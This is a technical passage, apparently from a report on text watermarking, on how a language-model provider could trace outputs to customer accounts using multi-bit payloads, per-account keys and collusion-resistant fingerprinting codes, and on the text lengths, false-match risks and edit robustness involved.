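*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, the 2026 evaluation of the binomial watermark, compares methods that reduce text quality by similar amounts, which makes it more informative for a provider that cares how its product reads. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,000 questions in 250 to 350 tokens each. Among marks that preserve the model's average probabilities, the exhaustive search of Fernandez and colleagues did best at 16 bits, with a match rate of 77.8%, compared with 15.8% for the binomial method. At 32 bits, where exhaustive search is too slow, no method recovered more than 0.3% of the messages, although the binomial method got 79% of the bits right.

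Results improve if the provider accepts some loss of quality. In one test with freer sampling, unmarked replies had a perplexity of 5.0. Among settings that kept perplexity below 6, the binomial method recovered 62.9% of 32-bit messages and the next best method 20.9%. In another test, which measured quality with a programming benchmark, the unmarked model solved 46% of the problems. Among settings that still solved at least 40%, the binomial method recovered 17.3% of 32-bit messages and the next best method 6.0%. Short messages are much easier to recover. At 8 bits, enough for 256 accounts, several methods recovered 96% or more with little loss of quality.

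The kind of model also matters. Most people use instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests and which tend to be surer of their next word than the base models they are built on. *Look It Up* found that about 6% of tokens landed on the wrong list with base models, even at a δ of 6, and more than 14% with instruction-tuned ones. In texts of 127 tokens, the length of a long product review, its edit-distance decoder recovered a 24-bit number from at least 97.5% of the base models' texts. It recovered the number from only 61.6% of the texts by the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, or 90.6% when the texts were 200 tokens long. A provider should therefore expect a lower match rate for its chatbot than the rate reported for a base model.

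### What editing does to the number

All those texts reached the decoder unedited. If a customer replaces a word, the votes of the tokens after it can also be spoiled, because the software used that word as context for them. If the pattern depends on the preceding three tokens, each replaced token spoils its own vote and the next three. Replacing 10% of the tokens at random then leaves about 66% of the votes intact (0.9⁴). If the pattern depends on one preceding token, about 81% remain intact.

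*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* tested the binomial watermark against other methods on 32-bit messages, using marks that hardly affect quality. With 10% of the words deleted, the binomial method still got 71% of the bits right, more than any other method, but the rate of complete recovery was close to zero for every method. Stronger marks helped a little. With 20% of the words deleted or replaced, the best rate of complete recovery at any strength was 6.8%. When GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased the texts, every method fell to about 50% of bits right, no better than guessing.

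Qu and colleagues had reported much better survival, again with a δ of 6 and a 20-bit message. After they replaced 10% of the tokens with other text, their decoder recovered 90% of the messages, against 32.4% for Yoo's. After paraphrasing, it recovered 80%, with error correction contributing 18 percentage points. They also proved that the number survives any 17 insertions, deletions or substitutions in an average paragraph, with an error probability of at most one in a thousand. The strong push helps, and so does making the pattern depend on only one preceding token, because each edit then spoils fewer votes.

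The result for paraphrasing has not held up with other paraphrasers. Jiang and colleagues ran the same method's 300-token texts through Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, at a low setting. Bit accuracy fell from 99.9% to 63.4%, too low to recover a 24-bit number except by luck. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, instead use paraphrasing models to embed the message, and report that the message survives both word substitution and sentence paraphrasing. But when a mark works by favouring tokens, a customer can usually remove the account number by asking a second model to reword the text.

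Insertions cause particular trouble when each token's place in the text determines its bit. One extra word at the start shifts every later bit, and in a position-by-position comparison the result has almost nothing in common with the right codeword. The edit-distance decoder in *Look It Up* allows for such shifts, yet recovered only about 60% of 20-bit numbers after random words making up 10% of the tokens were inserted. Shifts can also occur in unedited text, because the decoder receives the text without the original tokens and may split it differently. *Look It Up* cites a figure that a third of 200-token texts from Llama 2 7B have at least one token affected this way, so its software checks for the problem during generation.

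### When the number belongs to someone else

A missed mark names nobody, but a misread number can name an innocent customer even when the mark itself is beyond doubt.

In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the software embedded 24 bits in a 200-token passage about earthquakes, and the decoder recovered 23 of them (96%). The evidence for the mark was overwhelming, with a p-value (the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high) of about one in a billion. If the bits had been a customer number, and all 16.8 million possible numbers were in use, the provider would have had near-certain proof that its model wrote the passage but would have identified the wrong customer.

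Twenty-eight bits allow 268 million numbers, so with 180 million accounts, 67% of the numbers belong to someone. If a provider decodes a thousand marked paragraphs of 200 tokens, under the idealised assumptions above, it will get the right account from about 2, a number nobody has from 329, and the wrong customer's number from 669. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, consider naming the wrong customer more serious than missing a mark, because the provider may suspend or close that customer's account.

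Unused numbers and check bits reduce this risk but require more text. With twelve extra bits, used either way, only about one random misreading in several thousand would get through. The text would then have to hold 40 bits instead of 28, so a 95% chance of recovering the right number would take about 3,700 tokens instead of 2,400. In a short paragraph, unused numbers make a misreading likely to point to no account instead of the wrong one, but they don't make a correct reading more likely.

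A decoder can abstain when even the nearest number is too far off, rather than always returning it. *Look It Up* encodes each 24-bit number as a 127-bit codeword, and any two codewords differ in at least 35 places. Marked text from a base model typically differs from the right codeword in about 8 places, whereas unmarked text usually differs from every codeword in more than 30. A threshold in between rejects most unmarked text. The 127-token results above use such a threshold, set to let through at most 1% of unmarked texts. That is still a loose standard for accusing people, since up to one human-written review in a hundred could be matched to a customer's number.

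Abstention works only if the score separates marked from unmarked text. In *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran the method of Qu and colleagues and found that it reported a mark in more than 90% of unmarked texts. They blame the error-correcting code, which turns noise into a valid message as if repairing a damaged one. No rejection threshold solved the problem, because a stricter threshold lost genuine marks at the same rate as it removed false ones. But Jiang and colleagues perfectly separated the same method's unedited 24-bit texts from unmarked text. The two teams probably used different scores to decide whether a mark was present. If so, the false marks come from treating a successful decoding as proof of a mark, and a provider could avoid them without changing how it embeds the number.

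Kim and colleagues check the account number before they accept it. Their software repeats a short message in successive 31-token blocks, scrambling it differently in each. The decoder reads every block and picks the most frequent message. It then works out what each block should contain if that message is right and counts the matches. Noise may produce a valid message in one block, but it seldom produces the scrambled version that belongs there. In 200-token texts with 10% of the words replaced by synonyms, the method found 96.5% of the marks, with a false-positive rate of 2%. The message in these tests had only six bits, enough for 64 accounts. A longer message would have to be spread over several blocks, and a 200-token text has room for only six.

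Fu and Russell reserve some tokens for a presence mark that is the same for every customer and use the rest for the customer's number. The presence test therefore has the same false-positive rate for a thousand customers as for a hundred million. A decoder that instead tests for the mark using the best score among all customers becomes less reliable as customers are added, because the best of many chance scores keeps rising. The reserved tokens can't carry the number, though, and under the earlier assumptions a presence test alone would take 170 of the paragraph's 200 tokens.

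A decoder can also score how reliable each bit is, and *PURA* uses these scores when correcting the message. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* measured how many bits pass its binomial test at a 1% false-positive rate. When 32-bit messages were embedded without changing the model's average probabilities, 79% of bits were right, but only 41% were right and also passed the test. An investigator would then know about 13 of the 32 bits. If 180 million accounts had random 32-bit numbers, about 22,000 of them would match those 13 bits. That is too many to accuse anyone, but the match may be useful alongside other evidence.

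The 1% applies to each bit separately. In unmarked text, the chance that at least one of 32 bits passes is about 28%, so a few bits that pass don't show that a message exists. The p-values a detector reports can also be too low. When *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* ran two earlier detectors on 1,000 human-written news passages, both produced more false positives than their p-values implied. One was the detector of Jiang and colleagues, whose earthquake example includes an unmarked passage with a p-value of 0.0006. A p-value that low should occur in about one in 1,600 unmarked texts. The paper corrected both detectors by simulating the vote counts of unmarked text many times and comparing the real score with the simulated ones.

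A provider can also wait for more text. If a dozen 200-token messages certainly come from the same account, such as one scammer's side of a conversation, the decoder can add up the votes from all 2,400 tokens.

### Why images have more room

This shortage mostly doesn't affect images. Qu and colleagues note that text has much less redundancy than images or video, and that image watermarks have long carried many bits, while most work on text aimed only to detect whether a watermark was present. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* attributes the difference to words being discrete. Software can make a pixel slightly brighter, but to change a word it has to substitute another, and often only a few others fit.

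An image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 786,432 values that software can adjust up or down. If they share a 28-bit number equally, each bit gets about 28,000 votes, compared with seven in the paragraph of text. By a rough calculation, only 50.9% of the values would have to lean the right way for a 95% chance of reading the whole number correctly. A 100-bit message would need 51.9%. Real images offer less than this, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and compression discards fine detail, but the margin is large enough to absorb a good deal of loss.

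The extra room also makes naming the wrong account less likely. Numbering 180 million accounts takes only 28 of the 100 bits, which leaves 72 for error correction and checks. A provider that marks both pictures and text might therefore put a full account number in every picture and only a few bits, or none, in a short reply.

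## How zero-bit marks identify accounts that have their own keys

A reply too short to hold an account number can still be traced to an account if each customer has a separate key. Suppose the company with 16 customers marks all their texts with the ordinary green-list method and no payload, but uses a different key for each customer. If someone runs all 16 detectors on the forum paragraph and only the detector for account 11 finds its mark, the result identifies the same account as a decoded payload of 1011 would.

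The information comes from the choice of key. If all 16 customers were equally likely to have asked for the paragraph, finding the right key gives four bits of information, the equivalent of answering four yes-or-no questions. With N equally likely accounts, it gives log₂ N bits, or 27.4 bits for 180 million. This is an upper limit. A text too short to tell the keys apart conveys less, and so does a key whose owner produces most of the company's output, because an observer would have guessed that customer anyway. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, treat a choice among 2^ℓ keys and a payload of ℓ bits as the same problem, requiring the same amount of text. "Zero-bit" therefore describes the output of a single detector, and a set of detectors can reveal much more.

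The exhaustive search for a payload already works this way, because each message has its own green lists. Fernandez and colleagues describe using one key per message as an easy way to turn any zero-bit scheme into a multi-bit one. In practice, a payload decoder can recover any customer's number, while someone who holds only account 11's key can recognise that account's texts but can't tell the other 15 customers apart.

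### Trying every key

Aremu and colleagues write the procedure as a highest-score rule:

ê(x) = argmax over e of D(x, k_e)

Here x is the text, k_e is the key of account e, and D is the detector's score. The observer runs every account's detector, picks the account with the highest score, and accepts it only if that score passes the threshold for that account's key. Otherwise the observer abstains.

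In the 200-token paragraph, 130 tokens are green under account 11's key, and the highest count for any of the other 15 keys is about 112, as in the exhaustive search. At a 1% false-positive rate per key, the threshold is 117 green tokens, so only account 11 passes and the observer names it.

The rule needs a threshold because the observer would otherwise accuse somebody over every human-written paragraph, as would happen with a payload decoder that always returns a number. Thresholds alone aren't enough, because two or three accounts might pass at once.

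If all 16 accounts share a key, their detectors are identical. Each detector counts the same 130 green tokens, so picking an account is a 1 in 16 guess.

To name the account behind the matching key, the observer also needs the record of who holds which key. For marks that don't change the model's probabilities, Li and colleagues note that if keys are drawn at random, no method can identify the account better than a random guess without this record. Someone who has the keys but not the names can still link texts that match the same key.

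### An experiment with sixteen accounts

Aremu and colleagues tested the rule on twelve zero-bit methods. They ran the nine that mark text, including the green list and SynthID-Text, on Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, and the three that mark images on Stable Diffusion v2.1, an open image model. They simulated up to 16 accounts, each with its own key, and used the same prompts for all of them so that differences in subject matter couldn't identify an account. They tested 100 outputs per account.

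With 16 accounts, every method attributed at least 96% of the outputs correctly, compared with 6.25% for guessing. An attribution counted as correct only if the right key scored highest and passed its threshold, so the failures, at most 4% of outputs, include abstentions as well as wrong names. The lowest rates came from the image mark Tree-Ring and from Unigram, a variant of the green list that uses one fixed list for the whole text.

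This is good evidence that a provider with a handful of business customers could tell them apart without a payload. It is much weaker evidence about a consumer chatbot, mainly because of how the team set the thresholds. For each key, they chose the score that 1% of outputs made under other keys would exceed. This limits how often one customer's text matches another customer's key, which is the right comparison for telling customers apart. But the 1% applies to each key separately, and the team didn't use human writing to set the thresholds. The 96% also comes entirely from marked outputs, so it doesn't show how often the rule would name somebody for a text that no model wrote.

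The Tree-Ring result also may not extend to a provider with many accounts. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion turn random noise into a picture step by step. Tree-Ring hides a ring-shaped pattern in the frequencies of that starting noise, and its detector reverses the process to recover the noise and look for the ring. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), which introduced the method, left open whether a provider could give every customer a unique key. In the sixteen-account test, the keys differed not only in the pattern but also in the ring's radius, the shape of the marked area and the colour-like channel that held it. A provider would soon run out of such combinations.

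Another of the three image methods, *Hidden in the Noise* (Arabi, Feuer and colleagues, 2024), has far more keys and uses the whole starting noise as the mark. A secret value and an index number determine the noise, and the detector compares the noise it recovers from a picture with each candidate. Arabi, Feuer and colleagues put the chance that an unrelated noise pattern passes their threshold below 1 in 10¹⁹. Even with 180 million patterns to compare, the chance of a false match would be at most about 2 in 100 billion, whereas false matches are much harder to avoid in text.

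### False matches among many keys

Sixteen detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, get sixteen chances to be wrong about the same text. If the keys are independent, the probability that at least one of them matches a human-written paragraph is

1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 0.15

If 16 customers each have a key with a 1% false positive rate, about one human-written paragraph in seven would match at least one customer's key. Aremu and colleagues point out that scores under different keys may be correlated, but correlation can't raise the total above 16%, the sum of the individual rates. With 180 million keys at the same 1% rate, a human-written paragraph would match about 1.8 million accounts on average.

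A stricter threshold for each key fixes this. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1% with 16 keys, each key can have a rate of only 0.063%. The threshold for a 200-token text then rises from 117 green tokens to 123. If 65% of tokens in marked text are green, the share of marked texts that reach the threshold falls from 98% to 87%.

With 180 million keys, each key's false-positive rate has to be about 5.6 in 100 billion, which corresponds to a z of 6.45. A 200-token paragraph would need 146 green tokens to reach that, and only about 1% of marked paragraphs do. The forum paragraph, with 130 green tokens under the key of the customer who requested it, would fall 16 short. By chance, it would also have at least 130 under the keys of about 2,300 innocent accounts, and the highest of those counts would be around 140, above the customer's.

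The text must therefore be longer. If it has T tokens, unmarked text averages 0.5T green tokens and marked text 0.65T. For a 95% chance of passing, this gap of 0.15T has to cover the threshold, 6.45 standard deviations above the unmarked average, plus 1.645 standard deviations for marked texts that score below their own average:

0.15T = 6.45 × 0.5√T + 1.645 × 0.477√T

This gives T ≈ 715. The table shows the results for other numbers of accounts, along with the earlier figures for a payload read by majority vote without error correction.

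| Accounts | False-positive rate allowed per key | Threshold z | Tokens needed with separate keys | Tokens needed with an uncoded payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 170 | – |
| 16 | 0.063% | 3.23 | 255 | 200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 575 | 1,600 |
| 180 million | 5.6 in 100 billion | 6.45 | 715 | 2,400 |

For a large service, separate keys need less than a third as much text as the uncoded payload, because they don't divide the tokens among 28 bits. This comparison understates their advantage, since the figures for separate keys include the text needed to guard against accusing someone over human writing, while the payload's figures assume that the text is known to be marked.

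A better code can close much of this gap. *WeaveMark* (2026) spreads an error-corrected payload over the text and recovered 88.5% of 32-bit messages from 200 tokens, or 0.16 bits per token. If only 65% of tokens were on the favoured list, no code could carry even half that much, so the mark must have been stronger than the one in the table. A stronger mark would also shorten the text needed with separate keys. The saving of 1,700 tokens is relative to simple majority voting, so a provider that uses a good code would gain less by switching to separate keys.

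### Why the text grows slowly

Going from 16 accounts to 180 million multiplies the number of keys by 11 million but the length of text needed by less than three. Each doubling of the accounts adds one bit to the information the text must carry, so the length needed grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts.

Li and colleagues measured how the required text length grows with the number of accounts, using a green list on GPT-2 with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. Under the right key, 62% of the tokens were green, compared with 25% under any other. Naming the right account in half of the texts took 16 tokens with 256 accounts and 61 with 268 million, and each doubling of the number of accounts required 2.3 more tokens. These lengths are far shorter than those in the table because the mark was much stronger relative to chance, the target success rate was 50% rather than 95%, and the test did not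 have to reject human writing.

Detection with a known key worked almost perfectly from about 28 tokens, regardless of the number of accounts. Identifying the right account among a million took about 43 tokens for even a 50% success rate. Between those lengths, a text can be provably machine-made but match too many accounts to identify one.

In theory, a mark could identify an account from far fewer tokens than the green list needs. Li and colleagues prove that if a mark leaves the model's probabilities intact, naming one of N accounts takes about ln(N/ε)/h tokens, where ε is the accepted probability of naming an innocent one and h is the text's average entropy per token, in natural-log units. GPT-2's text had an h of about 3.8, so naming one of 180 million accounts with an ε of 1% would take six or seven tokens. The detector checks whether a key would have generated exactly this text. It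 needs the model's probabilities, which depend on the prompt, and a single changed word can ruin the match. Li and colleagues leave open how many tokens a mark that survives editing would need.

An earlier test shows how the rule performs on ordinary chatbot replies as the number of accounts grows. In 2023, Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with 100 marked texts each. The texts averaged 149 tokens and came from Guanaco-7B, an open model tuned to follow instructions. To simulate a larger service, the team added users who had written nothing, so that their identifiers could only cause errors. The program scored each text for every user, took the lowest p-value p, and corrected it for the number of users M:

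p_global = 1 − (1 − p)^M

At a global false-positive rate of one in a million, the green list identified the right user in 69% of texts among 10 users, 64% among 100, 59% among 1,000 and 55% among 10,000. Aaronson's method did somewhat worse, identifying the right user in 46% of texts among 10,000 users. Nearly all the failures were abstentions. The threshold was so strict that no text that passed it was attributed to the wrong user. If the green list kept losing four or five percentage points with every tenfold increase in users, it would still identify the right user for roughly a third of such texts among 180 million users, but nobody has tested this. The texts were also unedited.

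### Customers with unlucky keys

These calculations treat all keys as equally good, but the formula for false positives gives an average over keys. For any fixed text, a randomly drawn key passes the 1% threshold about 1% of the time. A customer keeps the same key, though, and that key may pass the threshold on more than 1% of ordinary writing.

In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 keys for each of several methods and tested them on a dozen collections of unmarked text, most with 10,000 documents. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, green-list keys averaged no more than 0.9% on any collection, but on the collection with the worst results, 14.7% of the keys had a rate above 1.5%. Common word pairs cause most of these high rates. In the version they tested, the preceding token alone determines the green list, and "the" precedes a large share of English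 nouns. If a key's list after "the" contains many common nouns, nearly every English text scores a little too high under that key.

If a provider gave such keys to a million customers, about 147,000 of them would, by chance, face this higher risk on that kind of text. When the provider tries all its keys on one text, the total number of false matches should still be about as expected, because unlucky and lucky keys offset each other. But the false matches would repeatedly fall on the same customers.

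The problem is worse for an authority that wants to know what a single account, such as account 11, has published. It needs only one key, so the search takes little compute, but it may run that key over ten million posts. To keep the chance of any false match at 1%, it would need a z of about 6 and posts of about 640 tokens, nearly as long as a search through 180 million keys would require. And if that one key has an unusually high false-match rate, there are no other keys with lower rates to offset it.

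A provider could measure each key's false-positive rate on sample texts and adjust its threshold, much as the sixteen-account experiment did. Dao and colleagues found that this works as long as the sample resembles the texts the detector is later run on. When they set the thresholds on one collection of web pages and tested them on others, the share of bad green-list keys on the worst collection rose to 23.8%.

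Samples also can't establish very low rates. With n sample texts, the smallest p-value this kind of calibration can give is 1/(n + 1). Establishing a rate of 5.6 in 100 billion would therefore require about 18 billion unmarked texts, scored under each of the 180 million keys. *WeaveMark* scores each text under 20 random keys, which yields nearly 40,000 scores for each text length. That is still far too few, so at this scale the provider has to rely on a formula.

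Basing the green list on the four preceding tokens instead of one removes most of the unlucky keys, but each edit then damages more of the mark. When Dao and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method, the share of unlucky keys fell from 11.8% to zero on web text and from 8.1% to 1.6% on program code, where long phrases recur.

They also recommend a much stricter threshold. If the average false-positive rate over all keys is very low, only a few keys can have a much higher rate, so a low enough average protects nearly every customer. For a target rate of 1%, they require a p-value of 0.0025%, which is one quarter of the square of the target. With this threshold, no green-list key had a rate above 1.5%, and the detector still found 99.3% of marked texts of 1,000 tokens, down from 99.8%. Applying the same correction to the rate needed for 180 million keys would raise the threshold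 from a z-score of 6.45 to about 9.5 and the text needed from 715 tokens to about 1,370.

Searching through all the keys also helps check the result, because nearly all the accounts are innocent and their scores show what chance produces on this particular text, however repetitive or unusual it is. In a marked text of 715 tokens, about 465 should be green under the right key and about 434 under the highest-scoring wrong key. A clear lead like this is stronger evidence than a score that barely passes, with several other accounts close behind.

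### The work of trying 180 million keys

The highest-score rule needs less text but more computing, because it takes 180 million detector runs for each text. If one run takes a millisecond, the search takes 50 hours on one processor, or three minutes on a thousand. That is practical for an investigator with one threatening letter, but checking ten million posts would keep a platform's thousand processors busy for 57 years.

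Separate keys also make it harder to check whether the company's model wrote a message, regardless of the account. A spam filter only has to detect that much, but if the customers' marks have nothing in common, it has to try every key. Cohen and colleagues reject separate keys for this reason, citing ChatGPT's reported 180 million monthly users, and build a scheme whose detection time grows only with the logarithm of the number of users.

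An investigator who already has a list of suspects can skip most of the search by testing only those accounts' keys. For 50 accounts, this takes 50 detector runs, and about 290 tokens are enough for a 95% chance of finding the right account at an overall false-positive rate of 1%. The list has to come from other evidence, and if the right account is not on it, the correct result is to name no account.

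The provider can also choose keys that are quicker to search. With the rotated lists of Fernandez and colleagues, the program generates random numbers only once per token and uses them to compute all the users' scores together, but the users no longer have independent secrets.

For images, the slow step is recovering the starting noise, and the detector of Arabi and colleagues does this only once per picture. It then looks for a match among all the stored patterns. Standard software for finding near neighbours can do this in time that grows with the logarithm of the number of patterns, but it uses more memory. Alternatively, the generator can add a second pattern that identifies a group of keys, so that the detector searches only that group. If someone damages the group pattern, the detector can search all the keys instead. The group pattern is a small payload, so this design combines a message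 with a search through keys.

### Tracing users on purpose

Lavaur and François (2025), in *WaterLLMarks*, use separate keys to follow users across different companies' services. A chatbot's request may pass through one company's search service, another's document store and a third's language model, and none of them can see the whole path. Lavaur and François mark the user's prompt, not the model's reply, so that each service can recognise whose request it is handling.

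Each user shares their own secret key with the service providers. Before a prompt leaves the user's computer, a program feeds the prompt and the key into SipHash, a function that returns a 64-bit tag. The program either puts the tag in brackets at the front of the prompt or hides it by replacing letters and spaces with similar-looking characters. The provider removes the tag to recover the original prompt, then tries its stored keys until one produces the same tag.

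The system therefore identifies users by key, not by message. The prompt carries 64 bits, but they don't encode an account number, and the same user's tag changes with every prompt. With each key, the provider learns only whether the tag is valid, the same yes-or-no result a zero-bit detector gives. After a match, the provider can grant access to documents, record usage, or link the user's requests across services, just as it could with a decoded account number.

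An exact tag avoids the statistical problems of the green list. A wrong key produces the right 64 bits only about once in 18 billion billion tries, so even 180 million keys would almost never give a false match. However, any change to the prompt invalidates the tag, and short prompts have too few replaceable characters to hide it. This happened with 358 of 520 test questions, so the program had a language model write longer versions, which worked for all but one. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, answers to prompts with the bracketed tag had an average similarity of 0.90 to the answers without a tag, and those with the hidden tag had 0.82.

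## Building a message from presence-only marks, and tracing users who combine outputs

With one key per account, finding the right one among 180 million accounts takes 180 million detector runs. A provider needs only 56 runs if it assigns keys to the binary digits of the account number rather than to accounts. Cohen and colleagues use this idea to turn a zero-bit watermark into a multi-bit one in a paper first titled *Enhancing Watermarked Language Models to Identify Users* (2024). They leave the zero-bit mark as it is and change only which key the software uses for each stretch of text.

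### Two keys for each digit

For an account number of L bits, the provider draws 2L independent keys, a "0 key" and a "1 key" for each position. Suppose L is 3, which is enough for eight accounts, and a customer has the number 101. The software writes this customer's replies as follows:

1. It picks one of the three positions at random.
2. It looks up the customer's bit at that position and takes the matching key. For position 2, this is the 0 key.
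3. It generates one block with that key. A block is a stretch of text long enough for the zero-bit detector to recognise.
4. It returns to step 1 until the reply is complete.

The decoder runs the zero-bit detector on the text six times, once with each key. Suppose the reply's six blocks encode positions 1, 3, 1, 2, 3 and 1, and someone publishes only the first three blocks.

| Position | Key found in the whole reply | Bit | Key found in the first three blocks | Bit |
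|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 key | 1 | 1 key | 1 |
| 2 | 0 key | 0 | neither | ⊥ |
| 3 | 1 key | 1 | 1 key | 1 |

The excerpt gives 1⊥1, which fits accounts 101 and 111. A majority-vote decoder would have guessed the middle digit, whereas this one marks it as missing. The detector should find none of the six keys in text a person wrote, so the same six runs also show whether the mark is present.

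Another conversion needs only one key per position, because the software marks the block for a 1 and leaves it unmarked for a 0. Bai objects that the detector then misses the unmarked blocks, although the model wrote them. Bai's own scheme starts from a one-bit mark. It treats text as binary digits and draws a pseudorandom number for each. To embed a 0, the software turns low numbers into the digit 0, and to embed a 1, it turns low numbers into the digit 1. The detector checks which of the two patterns the text follows, so one key per position would be enough. Bai also says that using several keys takes 2^L detector runs for an L-bit message. That is true if every message has its own key, but two keys per position take only 2L runs. A 28-bit message would need about 268 million runs with a key for every message and 56 with two keys per position.

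### What the proof needs from the zero-bit mark

Cohen and colleagues prove that their construction works with any zero-bit scheme that is sound, robust and undetectable. Soundness means that a key almost never matches text written without it. Otherwise, the decoder would match keys that were never used and read digits that nobody embedded.

In the proof, undetectability ensures that switching keys from block to block doesn't noticeably change the text. It also stops a customer from working out which block encodes which position. Someone who could recognise the blocks for position 2 could delete them all, and the decoder would never recover that digit, however much of the remaining text survived. A green list is detectable, so it doesn't meet this condition.

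Robustness was harder to define, because zero-bit schemes tolerate different kinds of editing. Cohen and colleagues therefore call a scheme robust if its detector finds the mark whenever the edited text "approximates enough blocks" of the model's output. Each scheme has its own rule for what counts as a block and how close a copy must be. The surviving blocks may come from several replies, which matters because people send many prompts and choose each one after reading the last answer. According to Cohen and colleagues, earlier proofs of robustness didn't cover this behavior.

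They prove that one existing undetectable scheme, by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, satisfies the definition. In that scheme, a block of ℓ tokens needs entropy on the order of λ√ℓ bits, where λ is the security parameter, so halving the entropy per token makes the block about four times as long. The guarantee also requires an exact copy, so it covers a customer who cuts a reply into pieces but not one who rewords every sentence.

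Given such a scheme, the multi-bit version is also sound and undetectable, and the decoder recovers the whole message if enough blocks survive.

### How many blocks must survive

Each surviving block reveals the digit at one random position, so some positions repeat before others appear at all. With three positions, six surviving blocks miss at least one position 26% of the time.

In general, k blocks all miss a given position with probability (1 − 1/L)^k, which is less than e^(−k/L). The chance that they miss any of the L positions is therefore at most L·e^(−k/L). To bring this down to e^(−λ), the decoder needs

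k = L(ln L + λ)

blocks. With the large values of λ that cryptographers use, ln L is small by comparison, so the requirement is on the order of L times λ.

Reading a complete 28-bit account number with 95% probability takes about 177 surviving blocks, and reducing the chance of a missing digit to one in a million takes 480. If a block were as easy to detect as the green-list text in the earlier calculations, where 65% of tokens are green, testing it for 56 keys with an overall false-positive rate of 1% would take about 290 tokens. The 177 blocks would then take about 51,000 tokens, or 38,000 words. Majority voting needed 2,400 tokens for the same account number because it only has to get more votes for the right value than for the wrong one at each position, whereas here every digit has to pass its own detection test.

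Choosing positions at random also increases the number of blocks needed. If the software took the positions in turn, 28 intact blocks would be enough, but a customer could then remove a chosen digit by deleting every 28th block. Random order prevents this because the customer can't tell which digit a block carries.

A provider that can accept a few missing digits needs much less text. After 2.3L blocks, or 64 blocks when L is 28, about a tenth of the positions are still missing. Three missing binary digits leave eight possible numbers, which may be enough for an investigator with other evidence.

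### Detecting first and tracing later

An account number for n accounts has about log₂ n binary digits, so the number of detector runs grows with the logarithm of n. This holds both for checking whether a text is marked and for identifying the account, as long as customers act alone. At a millisecond per run, 56 runs take less than a tenth of a second, so a spam filter could use the scheme on every message.

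The filter can also work with short messages. One surviving block is enough to show that the model wrote a text, as in the original zero-bit scheme. The remaining blocks are needed only to identify which account it was written for. As an excerpt gets longer, its mark becomes detectable, then matches fewer and fewer accounts, and finally matches only one.

Li and colleagues show that a better construction couldn't remove the gap between detecting and tracing for marks that shift each token's probabilities by a limited amount. If Δ is the largest average shift allowed per token, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, then the chance of naming the wrong one of N equally likely accounts from n tokens is at least

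1 − (nΔ + ln 2) / ln N

With 180 million accounts, ln N is about 19. If the text is so short that nΔ is 9, every possible decoder is wrong at least 49% of the time. In a simulation with a two-word vocabulary and 4,096 accounts, Li and colleagues detected 99% of marked texts at 1,400 tokens but named the right account for only 28%. At 2,200 tokens, they named the right account for 55%.

### Two customers splice their replies

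Suppose customers 101 and 011 each ask for an article and publish a mixture of the two. Their numbers differ at positions 1 and 2. If enough blocks from both articles survive, the decoder finds both the 0 key and the 1 key at those positions, and only the 1 key at position 3. Accounts 001, 011, 101 and 111 all fit this result, although 001 and 111 were not involved.

A short mixture of two customers' outputs can lead the provider to blame an innocent third customer. If the only surviving block for position 1 comes from customer 011 and the only one for position 2 comes from customer 101, the decoder reads 001 with no sign of a conflict. In a service with 28-bit account numbers, two random accounts differ at about 14 positions, so a mixture that shows both values at each of those positions fits 2¹⁴, or 16,384, numbers. If the service has 180 million accounts, about 11,000 of those numbers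 are assigned to customers.

Giving each account its own key avoids this problem, because each customer's part of the mixture still matches that customer's key. The detector can find both if both parts are long enough. Sharing keys between accounts makes the search faster, but it also lets customers combine their digits into someone else's number.

### Codes that name at least one colluder

Cohen and colleagues solve this with a fingerprinting code, which replaces each account's serial number with a much longer string of bits, its codeword. In their example, a film studio sends early copies to reviewers and wants to know who leaked one. The studio can make two versions of many scenes and give each reviewer a different combination. Reviewers who compare copies can swap the scenes that differ. But if all their copies have the same version of a scene, they can't put the other version into the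 leak.

The same limit applies to text. If every colluder has a 0 at some position, none of them has received a block made with that position's 1 key. Soundness then ensures that the detector won't find that key in anything they splice together. They can erase the digit by deleting blocks, but they can't turn it into a 1.

The best-known fingerprinting code, by the mathematician Gábor Tardos, uses this limit by making one digit rare at some positions. Suppose only 10% of accounts have a 1 at a certain position, and the decoder finds the 1 key there. Each account with a 1 gains 3 points, and each with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent account gains nothing on average, because 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. But at least one colluder must have a 1 there and gains 3 points. Other positions use other percentages, with the points adjusted to match, and the provider keeps the percentages secret.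 After adding up the points from many positions, the provider accuses the accounts whose totals exceed a threshold.

If m positions contribute to the totals, an innocent account's total typically differs from zero by about √m. The colluders' combined total grows in proportion to m, so with c colluders, at least one has a total proportional to m/c. For m/c to clearly exceed √m, m has to grow with c². It must also grow with log n to keep the highest of n innocent totals below the threshold.

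The guarantee covers one colluder rather than all of them, because one member may have supplied most of the text and another only a sentence. The provider can make the risk of accusing an innocent customer as small as it likes by lengthening the code. The guarantee assumes that the coalition has at most c members, a limit the provider must choose when it creates the codewords.

### What protection against collusion costs

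Some positions will be unreadable, so Cohen and colleagues use a code that tolerates gaps, which adds a factor of log² c. Tracing then takes on the order of

c² · log² c · log n · λ

surviving blocks. Growing from a million accounts to 180 million adds only 38% to this, but preparing for ten colluders instead of two multiplies it by about 276.

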